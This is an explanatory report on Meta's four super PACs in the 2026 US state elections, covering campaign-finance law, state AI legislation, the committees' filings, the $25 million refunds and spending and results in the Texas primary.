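# Meta's four super PACs in the 2026 state elections and how they divided between the parties

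## What a super PAC is and why Meta turned to state elections

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, financed four political committees to influence the 2026 US state elections. In 2025 it put $65 million into the first two, one national and one for California. In February 2026 the press reported two more, one backing Republicans and the other Democrats. All four exist to elect state politicians friendly to the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, and journalists call them super PACs. A political action committee (PAC) collects money and spends it on elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them.

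### How a company may spend on elections

The rules depend on whether someone gives money to a candidate or spends it independently to help that candidate. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). It held that Congress may cap gifts to candidates, because a large gift can buy a favour, but may not cap what people spend on their own political speech.

Congress has barred companies from giving to federal candidates since 1907. A company may instead set up a PAC, pay its running costs, and ask its managers and shareholders to contribute their own money. An individual may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC may normally give a candidate up to $5,000 for the primary and another $5,000 for the general election. According to Meta's web page on its political activity, its own PAC dates to 2011, when the company was still called Facebook.

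States set their own rules for contributions to candidates for state office. Texas forbids corporate contributions to candidates, while California and Illinois allow them up to a limit. Virginia has no limit on contributions, as Massoglia (2025) notes in *Money in Politics Roundup*, a brief for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Meta gives directly to state candidates where the law permits and has published lists of those contributions going back to 2013.

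Two court rulings of 2010 opened a much wider channel. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent expenditures by corporations. An independent expenditure is money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any candidate's campaign. The majority reasoned that such spending does not corrupt, because the candidate has no hand in it and so has nothing to trade. Two months later a federal appeals court drew the consequence in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*: if independent spending does not corrupt, then neither do gifts to a group that does nothing else, and Congress may not cap those gifts. Super PACs grew out of the two rulings together. In 2012 the Supreme Court applied *Citizens United* to a Montana law, which settled that states cannot ban independent corporate spending either. A company that may not give a Texas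 legislator one dollar may therefore spend a million dollars on advertisements urging people to vote for that legislator. (The dissenters in *Citizens United* thought the premise naive, since a politician can be grateful for help that nobody arranged.)

Super PACs are less separate from candidates in practice than the rules suggest. A super PAC may not design its advertisements with a campaign or act on the campaign's private plans, but it may consult everything the campaign publishes, including photographs and slogans that campaigns put on their websites partly for this purpose. Super PACs pay more than candidates for the same airtime in the weeks before an election, because broadcasters must offer their lowest rate to candidates but not to outside groups.

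Meta describes its four committees as "Section 527" organizations. Section 527 of the US tax code exempts political organizations from income tax on the contributions they collect and spend on elections. It covers party committees and candidates' own committees as well as super PACs, so the label does not show what election law allows a committee to do. Section 527 organizations generally have to disclose their donors, to the tax authorities or to an election agency, whereas many politically active nonprofits do not. For example, Public First Action, a nonprofit with several PACs that favours AI safeguards, keeps its donors private, as CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported. Its $20 million gift from the AI company Anthropic is public because Anthropic announced it.

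### Meta's giving before 2025

For most of its history, Meta kept to smaller forms of political spending. Its federal PAC gave out employees' money in amounts capped by law. Meta says the PAC's criteria include a candidate's agreement with company policy, the size of Meta's presence in the district and "political balance". Large American companies that want to stay on good terms with both parties ordinarily give this way. Under the legal caps, a federal PAC would have to write 9,000 cheques of the maximum size to give away the $45 million that Meta put into its national committee in September 2025.

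Meta's most conspicuous gift before the super PACs was $1 million for President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. Massoglia records that Google, Amazon and Nvidia gave the same amount and Microsoft gave $750,000, to a fund that reached $245 million. An inaugural fund pays for ceremonies after the election, so a gift to it may earn goodwill but cannot change who holds office.

Meta was already active in politics. It lobbied heavily in Washington and the state capitals, and its list of trade associations and chambers of commerce has more than a hundred names. But it had not spent tens of millions of dollars of corporate money to influence who won elections.

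### Primaries, open seats and the price of a state race

Most state legislators must win two elections to take their seats. Voters choose each party's candidate in the primary, and those candidates face each other in the general election in November. Many districts lean so heavily toward one party that its candidate is nearly certain to win in November. In those districts, the primary effectively decides who holds the seat. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in general elections, so each vote has more influence on the result.

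Primary rules vary by state. In Illinois the candidate with the most votes wins, even with a third of the total. In Texas a candidate needs more than half, and if nobody gets that, the top two compete in a runoff some weeks later, usually with even fewer voters. California puts all legislative candidates on one primary ballot regardless of party, and the top two advance to November. In a safe Democratic district both can be Democrats, in which case the competitive election is in November.

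An open seat is one whose current holder is not running. Legislators who seek reelection win well over 90% of the time, helped by a known name, a donor list and the reluctance of strong rivals to challenge them. Money spent against them is mostly wasted. In a race for an open seat, the candidates are often little known, and a few weeks of mail and advertising can supply most of what voters learn about them.

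State races are also small. The average US House district has about 760,000 people, while in the 2020 census the average Texas House district had about 194,000 and the average Illinois House district about 109,000. If 20,000 people vote in one party's primary in a Texas House district, a group that spends $500,000 there spends $25 per voter, enough to reach each of them with mail and phone ads for weeks. California is the exception, because its state senate districts have about 988,000 residents each, more than a congressional district, and campaigns there cost more as a result.

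Political money goes further in state races than in congressional ones. The two largest AI groups in federal races were Public First Action and Leading the Future, whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. By the end of June 2026 the two groups had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates, by CNBC's count, or about $1.1 million per candidate. At that rate, Meta's $65 million would cover about 59 races. It would cover 650 at $100,000 each, a sum that can still dominate a quiet state legislative primary.

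### State AI bills and the "patchwork"

Meta turned to state elections partly because they are cheap and partly because states have been writing the rules on AI in the absence of a general federal law. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, logged fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and more than 600 in 2024. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 bills for 2025, of which 144 became law. By March 2026, with many legislatures still sitting, its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* already listed 1,561 bills from 45 states.

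Industry groups complain that this activity creates a "patchwork" of state rules. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the startup lobby group Engine, argues that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, and that the inconsistency is a bigger problem than any single rule. Engine has a stake in the issue, and Meta names it among the outside groups it works with. The developer of a chatbot used in many states must either build different versions for different states or apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, in which case one legislature in effect governs the whole country. Supporters of the state laws answer that the alternative has usually been no rule at all. According to Massoglia, these laws include measures against discrimination by AI systems, protections for minors and requirements that companies be transparent with consumers.

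The raw totals overstate the burden because they include bills on any subject that touches AI, most of which die in committee. Trackers that use other definitions get quite different numbers. According to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), the National Conference of State Legislatures found just over 800 bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C. by 20 March 2026. That is roughly half of MultiState's total for the same month. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) included only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It counted 210 for 2025, of which 20 had passed.

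Counts of enacted laws are probably a better guide. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), at New York University's Center on Technology Policy, found that states enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 enacted by the same date in 2025. The number of states involved fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. The subjects changed too. Fourteen of the new laws dealt with companion chatbots, programs that simulate a friend or partner, and most of those built on two earlier laws from California and New York. Legislatures nearly stopped considering broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. State laws are converging somewhat, which slightly weakens the complaint that they form a patchwork, though Brennen also found the parties split over details such as how strictly a chatbot's operator must check a user's age.

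### Federal preemption at the end of 2026

Industry's preferred solution to a patchwork of state laws is federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state one. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars states from going further than the federal rule, or a floor, which lets states add protections but not remove them. A company that wants the same obligations nationwide needs a ceiling.

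Congress has so far enacted neither. In 2025 Republicans attached a moratorium on state AI regulation to the president's budget bill, but in July every senator except Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to remove it. Meta made its $45 million contribution two months later. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. From a technology company's point of view that summer, Congress had just declined to stop the states, so the next laws would come from state legislators.

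President Trump then tried to get the same result without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened states with "onerous" laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes the administration also directly pressuring Republicans in Florida and Utah. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. By then Colorado had replaced that law with a weaker one, before any court ruled on the suits against it.

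It is doubtful that any of this can displace a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that neither a president nor the commission has that power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He seems right on the main point. An executive order directs federal officials and does not bind state legislatures, and an agency can override state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The threat of lawsuits and lost money may still have discouraged some states. Brennen thinks this is possible because fewer states passed AI laws, but found no clear pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at risk.

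The leading bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act is fairly narrow. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but states could still regulate businesses that use AI and protect minors. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

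The November elections moved the debate further from what industry wanted. In July the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, had told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". His party has since lost the House, and on 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, making the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a stronger bill with narrower preemption in the first months of 2027. Hashim made that forecast the morning after the election, and it depends on President Trump signing the bill. The FRONTIER Act lapses when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

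## The four committees in their registration papers

Meta announced the first two of its four committees in August and September 2025. It created the other two that November, but the press did not report them until 18 February 2026.

| Committee | Formed or announced | Party backed | Territory | People in charge | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| META California | Announced August 2025 | Either | California | Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, Meta executives | Meta |
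| American Technology Excellence Project (the umbrella committee) | Announced 23 September 2025 | Either | State races nationwide | Brian Baker; Hilltop Public Solutions | Meta |
| Forge the Future Project | First reporting period began 20 November 2025 | Republicans | State and local races, starting in Texas | Khaki Brownlow, treasurer | Umbrella committee (expected); Meta |
| Making Our Tomorrow | First reporting period began 18 November 2025 | Democrats | State and local races, starting in Illinois | Brian Rice, chair; Nhi Pham, treasurer; Peter Kauffman, spokesman | Umbrella committee (expected); Meta |

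### How the money was meant to flow

Meta split its $65 million between two committees. META California, which is separate from Meta's other three committees, received $20 million. The umbrella committee received the remaining $45 million and was expected to pass some of it to its two party arms, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow. Each arm backs candidates of one party, while Meta funds both.

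Tax filings largely match this plan. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, republishes the reports that political organizations send to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its state page, ProPublica's *California*, lists two payments of $2 million each by the umbrella committee on 17 February 2026. Each party arm took in $2.75 million that quarter. But Making Our Tomorrow, the Democratic arm, also received $750,000 directly from Meta, according to Illinois records. Without that money, its total would be $2 million, the size of one of the umbrella committee's payments. So at least the Democratic arm seems to have received money from both the umbrella committee and Meta itself.

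The umbrella committee and META California can each back candidates of either party, while the two arms were each set up to back only one. Meta has not explained why it wanted separate arms when the umbrella committee could legally have paid for the same advertisements. One likely reason is that the early targets were party primaries. A mailing from a group that also helps Democrats in Illinois may put off a Republican primary voter in Texas, and a committee that backs only Republicans avoids this problem. Separate committees can also hire consultants who work for only one party.

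The extra layer makes the original donor slightly harder to trace. A committee that receives money from another committee lists the other committee as its donor, so a reader has to look up the other committee's filings too. Here that is easy, because the umbrella committee's $45 million came from a single gift from Meta.

### Who runs them

Meta hired outside consultants to manage its national umbrella committee. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) named them as Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. Quartz (2025) described Baker as the committee's leader and Hilltop as a co-manager. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his own relations with Republican officials. At the launch, Meta could not yet say how many people the committee would employ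 or which states it would enter first.

Meta kept closer control of its California committee. Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* (2025), citing Politico, said two of the company's own policy executives, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, would probably lead it. Rice is Meta's vice president of public policy and also spoke for the company when it launched the umbrella committee.

Rice also chairs Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. State records republished in Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow* list Rice in Washington, D.C., the treasurer, Nhi Pham, in San Francisco, and the committee itself in Chicago. A serving Meta executive is therefore the formal head of the Democratic arm, although Peter Kauffman is its public spokesman. The Republican arm's tax filing names only a treasurer, Khaki Brownlow. A treasurer is responsible for the accuracy of a committee's reports but often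 has no say in which candidates it supports, so the filing does not show who chose the Texas slate. Baker was the senior Republican in the wider operation and so the most likely person to have chosen it, but the filing does not link him to the arm.

### What the IRS publishes

Section 527 organizations register with the IRS on Form 8871, which they must file within 24 hours of forming. The form lists a group's purpose, officers and related organizations. Groups report their money on Form 8872, which identifies donors of $200 or more a year and payments of $500 or more.

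The registration data in ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow* list Meta Platforms as a related organization for both party-aligned committees. Both groups gave the same purpose, to "support or oppose the election of state and local candidates," and neither entry mentions a party or AI. Their first financial reports begin on 20 and 18 November 2025 respectively, probably the days the groups were formed.

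The IRS data, however, leave out almost a third of what Meta put in. A group that works only on state or local elections and already files public reports with a state does not have to file Form 8872, and META California appears to use this exemption. ProPublica's tally of gifts by California donors, which is based on these forms, shows $46 million from Meta over two years. That is enough to cover the $45 million to the umbrella committee but not the $20 million to META California. META California is also missing from the ranking of the largest groups in ProPublica's *527 Explorer*, although $20 million would have been enough to include it. Missing paper filings cannot explain the gap, because the IRS has required groups to file Form 8872 electronically for periods since 2020.

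ProPublica ranks the umbrella committee tenth in the country by money received over the last two years of data, level with the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, the party's national organization for state legislative races. Meta supplied the umbrella committee's money in one payment, while the Democratic committee raises its money from many donors.

Reports on Form 8872 also come late. In an election year a group may file every quarter, with each of the first three reports due 15 days after the quarter ends. The party arms chose this schedule, so their first reports showing any money were not due until 15 April 2026, after the primaries in Texas on 3 March and Illinois on 17 March. The same delay may explain when news of the refunds came out. The umbrella committee returned money to Meta in July and August, but the New York Times reported this on 16 October (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg's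 $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*), the day after third-quarter reports were due.

Even if a committee reports promptly, it does not have to say which candidate each payment was meant to help, which is what most voters want to know. It must list only the recipient and purpose of each payment, and the recipient is usually a consulting or advertising firm. Information about the candidates has to come from the states.

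### What the states publish

California requires a sponsored committee to include its sponsor's name in its own. One way a committee qualifies as sponsored is by getting at least 80% of its money from a single organization. This rule probably explains the contrived name "Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California", in which the initials of the first four words also spell META. California also requires a committee's advertisements to name its largest donors, and in the last 90 days before an election, committees must report large independent expenditures within 24 hours. The committee's name suggests that Meta did not try to hide its role in its home state, and it would have had little chance of doing so under these rules.

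In Texas the Republican arm files as "Forge the Future Project With Meta" and lists Meta as its "controlling entity", meaning that Meta directs the committee. This is a stronger term than the IRS registration's "related organization", which could be a donor or an affiliate. Texas Scorecard's *Meta-Backed PAC Pumps Over $1.2 Million Into Texas Republican Primaries* found that the arm's reports listed Meta as the source of $1.365 million received in February. That account of the funding does not mention the umbrella committee, which was supposed to fund the arm.

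Texas also publishes campaign finance reports before voting ends. Despite its title, the Texas Ethics Commission's *8 Days Before General Election Report* (2026) is an index of reports due on 23 February, eight days before the primary. For each candidate or committee, it gives an identification number, the period covered and totals for contributions, spending, cash and loans, with a link to the full report. Most of the reports run to 21 February. Texans could therefore learn about spending on the race more than a week before the primary and seven weeks before the IRS deadline for the same quarter.

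Illinois registers Making Our Tomorrow as an independent expenditure committee, the state's equivalent of a super PAC. Its name there does not include Meta, and its stated purpose is "Support canddidates [sic] and communities." The record lists Rice as chair and Meta as the only donor, with a single contribution on 12 February 2026, the day after the committee filed its statement of organization.

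Illinois requires separate reports of large contributions and independent expenditures within days. By 9 March the committee had reported 39 payments, all to one firm, Progressive Campaign Solutions LLC, so the list of payees does not show how much went to printers, broadcasters or the consultants' own fees. The separate expenditure reports identify the candidates.

The state filings appear sooner and are more specific than the IRS reports, but each covers only one state. A committee that moves into another state may have to register again there, under that state's rules and perhaps under a different name. The IRS reports can show money passing between committees and across state lines, but they also give only part of Meta's effort.

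### Why federal trackers miss them

Most public tallies of AI money in the 2026 elections left out Meta's four committees because the committees work on state races and have nothing to file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The FEC oversees the financing of elections for president, the Senate and the House. Super PACs that spend on those races register with the FEC and file reports, which it puts in one searchable database. When Meta's umbrella committee launched, Axios called it a "nonfederal PAC", which is a more exact term than "super PAC".

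In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) used FEC records to track Leading the Future and Public First and found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries. That figure is sound for Congress, but a count of federal spending would miss all of Meta's $65 million, which is a larger sum.

Searching the FEC's data for Meta can make the company look like a minor donor, because the search returns its older federal PAC. That PAC raised $172,368 in the 2024 election cycle and made no independent expenditures, according to ProPublica's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Pac*. Meta gave the umbrella committee about 260 times that amount.

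The information is available elsewhere, but fewer people look at it. Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, told ProPublica that FEC filings are "a lot more searchable and therefore a lot more visible" than those of Section 527 groups, so reporters and investigators find more in them. Mayer was describing these groups in general, but his remark fits Meta's well, since its umbrella committee was among the ten largest groups in the IRS data but did not appear in the database that political reporters use most.

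Confusion between the two systems also led Common Dreams, a progressive news site, to report incorrectly that Making Our Tomorrow would work on congressional races in Illinois and that Forge the Future Project would do the same in Texas. Both groups had told the IRS that their purpose was to influence state and local elections. Spending on a congressional race would have brought them under the FEC's rules.

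### Whether Meta launched the party arms "quietly"

Press accounts in February 2026 said that Meta had started the two party arms "quietly", which is fair compared with how it introduced the first two committees. Meta gave Axios the news of the umbrella committee as an exclusive, with a statement from Rice and a spokesperson, Rachel Holland, to explain its aims. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* quoted a Meta statement about the California committee. The party arms seem to have had no such introduction. On 2 February 2026, more than ten weeks after they were formed, AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* still described an operation of two committees.

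Meta's own website was also slow to list all four committees. An earlier version of its page on political activity lists only META California and the umbrella committee, described as "newly formed". That version links to Meta's lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025, so it dates from January 2026 or later, when the arms were already registered. A later version lists all four committees and includes a lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026, so it must date from July or later. The pages don't show whether Meta added the arms before the primaries or months afterwards.

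Meta did not conceal its role, even if it acted quietly. That role appears in the IRS registrations of both arms, and even more clearly in the state filings. Meta made its vice president the chair of one arm and allowed the other to carry its name in Texas, which it would hardly have done if it were trying to hide.

Nothing drew attention to the two arms until February. Their reports for the end of 2025 showed no contributions or spending. Making Our Tomorrow filed in Illinois on 11 February and received Meta's money the next day. The umbrella committee made its two payments on 17 February, the first day of early voting in the Texas primary. The press reports came a day later.

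## Where the $65 million went, and the $25 million that was returned

The two party arms together received about $5.5 million, most of it from the umbrella committee's $45 million. In the summer of 2026, the umbrella committee and META California returned $25 million of Meta's $65 million, which left $40 million for politics. By late July, known spending on elections was a little over $6 million.

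| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Meta | META California | $20 million |
| September 2025 | Meta | Umbrella committee | $45 million |
| 12 February 2026 | Meta, according to Illinois records | Making Our Tomorrow | $750,000 |
| 17 February 2026 | Umbrella committee | Apparently one payment to each party arm | $2 million each |
| February 2026 | Meta, directly or through the umbrella committee | Forge the Future Project | $1.365 million, probably overlapping with the line above |
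| July and August 2026 | Umbrella committee | Meta | $22 million in two refunds |
| August 2026 | META California | Meta | $3 million |

### Two committees or four, but one total

When Meta launched the umbrella committee, it told Axios only that it was investing "tens of millions". The exact figure, $45 million, comes from IRS filings. *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026), a review of AI money in the elections by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, dates the state filing for the California gift to August 2025. Meta announced the committee the same month, so August is a safer date than July.

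Politico, in a story AllSides carried on 2 February 2026, counted only the two committees that had received Meta's large gifts. On 18 February the New York Times gave the same $65 million but counted four super PACs, because it included the party arms. The different counts don't change the total. If Meta gives a dollar to the umbrella committee, which passes it to Forge the Future Project, both committees report a contribution, but Meta has given only one dollar.

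Meta's contributions are easy to count twice. In late February, Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) listed Meta's contribution to the umbrella committee as $45 million and then, citing the Times, said the company was "now putting $65 million into" the two party arms. Taken literally, those figures add up to $110 million before any money for California. The arms actually received less than a tenth of the $65 million.

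The total also excludes Meta's direct contributions to state candidates and its gifts to committees outside the four, such as California Leads.

### Whether Meta paid the party arms directly

金融界 says all of the arms' $5.5 million came from the umbrella committee. That is probably right for most of it, but the $750,000 in the Illinois records arrived five days before the committee made its two $2 million payments, so it cannot have come from those. Either Meta paid it directly, as the records indicate, or the committee made an earlier payment that the arm reported under Meta's name.

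The $1.365 million in Texas is harder to trace. Waltens, the Texas Scorecard editor who reported it, named Meta as the source. An anonymous online tracker built on state and federal filings, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), also lists Meta as the donor and gives the date as 23 February. That was the deadline for the last report before the primary, so it is more likely the filing date than the date of the gift. But the Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026) described the Texas arm as "backed by a $45 million investment" from Meta, which suggests the money came from the umbrella committee.

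The amounts do not show which account the money came from. The total of $1.365 million matches neither the $2 million that the umbrella committee seems to have sent nor the $2.75 million that the arm reported to the IRS, though it is about half of the $2.75 million. One explanation is that the Texas reports cover only the money the arm set aside for Texas, and list Meta because it controls the committee, whichever account the money came from.

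ProPublica's tally of Meta's gifts in the IRS data gives some help here, because its $46 million is about $1 million more than the gift to the umbrella committee. That leaves room for a direct payment of $750,000 in Illinois or one of $1.365 million in Texas, but not for both, which would bring the total to $47.1 million. Since the Illinois record is the clearer of the two, at least part of the Texas money probably came through the umbrella committee. (Meta publishes a semi-annual list of its corporate gifts to Section 527 organizations, which ought to show any payment it made to the arms itself.)

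Any direct gift from Meta to an arm comes on top of the $65 million, so the company probably gave closer to $66 million before the refunds.

### The refunds

The New York Times reported on 16 October 2026 that Meta had taken back part of its money. According to Anastasakos, the umbrella committee refunded $22 million in two payments, in July and August, and META California refunded $3 million in August. A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to answer further questions.

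Meta had paid the $65 million, and most of it had been in the committees' accounts for the better part of a year. Someone at Meta or at the committees had to decide to return the $25 million. Some coverage described the $65 million as a pledge, which makes the refunds sound like money Meta promised but never paid.

The umbrella committee returned 49% of what Meta had given it, which was well over half of what remained after its payments to the party arms. META California returned only 15%. Whatever the "adjustments" were, they fell mainly on the national effort and left the one in Meta's home state largely intact.

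Nothing in the law stops Meta from giving the money again.

The IRS form has one schedule for money received and one for money paid out, so the $22 million in refunds probably appears among the umbrella committee's expenditures, along with its payments to the party arms. Together these total at least $26 million, and the committee's total expenditures for 2026 would overstate its campaign spending by that much.

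### What the committees had spent and what could be left

META California was the largest known spender. 金融界 reported that it had spent more than $4.3 million by late July 2026, compared with more than $1.3 million by the Republican arm in Texas and more than $650,000 by the Democratic arm in Illinois. ProPublica puts the Republican arm's spending slightly higher, at $1.4 million, perhaps because the IRS reports include overheads or costs outside Texas.

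The anonymous tracker gives a much lower total for Meta, $1.9 million up to 22 June, and lists both the umbrella committee and META California as "dormant". Its total is about right for Texas and Illinois, but it uses federal, Texas and Illinois filings and not California's, so it could not include META California's spending. The umbrella committee was not dormant either, since it made its two $2 million payments in February.

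None of these sources gives a cash balance for any of the four committees. The most each could have had left is its known receipts minus its known payments.

| Committee | Received | Refunded to Meta | Known spending or transfers | Most it could have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella committee | $45 million | $22 million | $4 million to $5.5 million passed to the party arms | $17.5 million to $19 million |
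| META California | $20 million | $3 million | Over $4.3 million by late July | $12.7 million |
| Forge the Future Project | $2.75 million | None known | About $1.4 million by July | About $1.4 million |
| Making Our Tomorrow | $2.75 million | None known | Over $650,000 in Illinois by late July | $2.1 million |

These ceilings add up to roughly $34 million, more than half of Meta's original $65 million. The true balances were almost certainly lower, because the umbrella committee must have paid its consultants and may have spent money on candidates in other states. All four committees also had three more months to spend before the November election. The Times reported in October that META California had spent about $1.2 million on the Democratic nominee for governor, and some or all of that may have come after the July total.

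The figures available here end with spending totals from late July and refunds from August. Groups on the IRS's quarterly schedule must file a report 30 days after a general election, which in 2026 meant 3 December, with figures up to 23 November. State reports that run to the end of the year are due in early 2027. These filings should show how much each committee had left after the election and whether Meta took back more money.

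### Possible reasons for the refunds

The explanation that best fits the figures is that Meta had given the national effort far more money than it was using. In Illinois the tracker logged $286,000 of spending by Making Our Tomorrow between 5 and 16 March, the last days before the primary. It then logged no spending by either party arm up to 22 June. At that point the arms still held up to $3.5 million between them, and the umbrella committee held about $40 million more with no obvious use for it.

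This explains why there was money to return, but not why Meta wanted it back before November, even though the umbrella committee could have kept it for the general election or for 2028. If Meta still had the ambitions it had in 2025, it would probably have left the money there. The refunds therefore suggest that Meta had also decided to do less outside California, at least for now.

The election calendar may partly explain the return of the $25 million. If Meta's plan was mainly to win primaries, most of its opportunities had passed by the end of August. The AI groups active in federal races also cut back after the primaries, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. But Meta knew the calendar when it gave the money in 2025, so the end of the primaries cannot be the whole reason unless Meta had overestimated how many primaries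 it would enter.

Observers of the federal groups tend to attribute the refunds to public hostility to AI money. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The timing fits this explanation, since the first refund came within weeks of the 23 June congressional primary in New York, where two rival AI networks had spent $21.3 million on a single candidate. Greg Brockman of OpenAI later dropped a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, telling staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). His decision became public only around 1 October, so it parallels Meta's but probably did not cause it. But if Meta was worried mainly about its reputation, it is odd that it left $17 million of its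 gift with the committee that has "Meta" in its name.

Events in Washington look like a weak explanation for the refunds, though they could have made state races seem less important. The FRONTIER Act, which would override some state laws on AI developers, reached the House in July, the month of the first refund, but it was narrow and far from passing. Some states were also becoming stricter, which gave Meta more reason to care about state politicians. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, for example, had just signed a moratorium on data centers.

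A change of people or strategy inside Meta could also explain the refunds. According to Meta's web page on its political activity, its head of global policy is responsible for all its political contributions, so a new approach from the policy leadership could have changed the plan quickly. *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Joel Kaplan, the company's Republican policy chief, announced his departure in October, shortly before an election that Democrats were expected to win. We can infer little about the refunds from his departure, because he announced it at least two months after them and there is no evidence that it was already settled in the summer.

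Meta may also have preferred to seek influence through the president. Anastasakos notes that Zuckerberg signed President Trump's voluntary accord on AI safeguards in September and Meta gave $5 million to Trump's White House ballroom project. Nothing connects these to the refunds, and Meta could easily have afforded both the ballroom gift and the super PACs. It is also hard to believe that Meta needed the cash, since it says it is investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in AI, and $25 million is 0.025% of even $100 billion.

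## Spending and results in Texas and Illinois

Meta's Republican super PAC did better in its first primaries than its Democratic one. In Texas, Forge the Future Project spent about $1.23 million on 12 Republicans before the 3 March primary. The candidate it spent the most on lost, but the other 11 won their nominations. Democrats defeated three of those 11 in November. In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow backed four Democrats for the state House in the 17 March primary, and three lost.

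### The Texas primary

| Candidate | Office sought | Incumbent or open seat | Meta's spending | March primary | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | Open (Hancock was acting comptroller) | $495,000 | Lost | Not on the ballot |
| Trent Ashby | Senate, District 3 | Open | $194,000 | Won, 62% | Won, 69% |
| David Cook | Senate, District 22 | Open | $174,000 | Won, 67% | Won, 56% |
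| Brett Ligon | Senate, District 4 | Open (vacant) | $152,000 | Won, 74% | Won, 58% |
| Cole Hefner | House, District 5 | Incumbent | $38,000 | Won, 76% | Won |
| Cody Harris | House, District 8 | Incumbent | $38,000 | Won, 75% | Won |
| Morgan Meyer | House, District 108 | Incumbent | $29,000 | Won | Won |
| Helen Kerwin | House, District 58 | Incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Won, 66% | Won, 68% |
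| Pat Curry | House, District 56 | Incumbent | $27,000 to $30,000 | Won, 69% | Won |
| Caroline Harris Davila | House, District 52 | Incumbent | $23,000 | Won, 87% | Lost |
| Lacey Hull | House, District 138 | Incumbent | $21,000 | Won | Lost |
| Janie Lopez | House, District 37 | Incumbent | $9,000 | Won | Lost |

The sums are rounded from the arm's reports to the state, which Waltens broke down by candidate. Those reports stop in late February, so they omit the last days before the vote. The omitted spending must be small, because the arm told the IRS that it spent $1.36 million from January to March, according to ProPublica, which leaves about $130,000 for those days and any overheads. Nearly all the money went through FP1 Strategies, a consulting firm in Virginia, and paid for digital advertising, mail and phone calls.

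Hancock, then the acting comptroller, received 40% of the money. The comptroller collects Texas's taxes and keeps its accounts. The office also decides which data centers qualify for a sales-tax exemption, which may be one reason Meta cared who held it. Hancock had left the state Senate in June 2025 to become the office's chief clerk and had never been elected comptroller.

The $495,000 was not a large sum for a statewide race. The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission, part of the Leading the Future network, spent about $511,000 on advertisements for Jessica Steinmann, who won the Republican nomination in one of Texas's 38 congressional districts. Meta spent slightly less to reach Republican voters in all 38 districts. Hancock might have lost in November even with the nomination, since Democrats won every statewide office on the ballot.

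Meta's money was more concentrated in the state Senate races. Four Republican seats had no incumbent running in the primary, and Meta backed a candidate in three of them. In the fourth, District 11, only one Republican ran.

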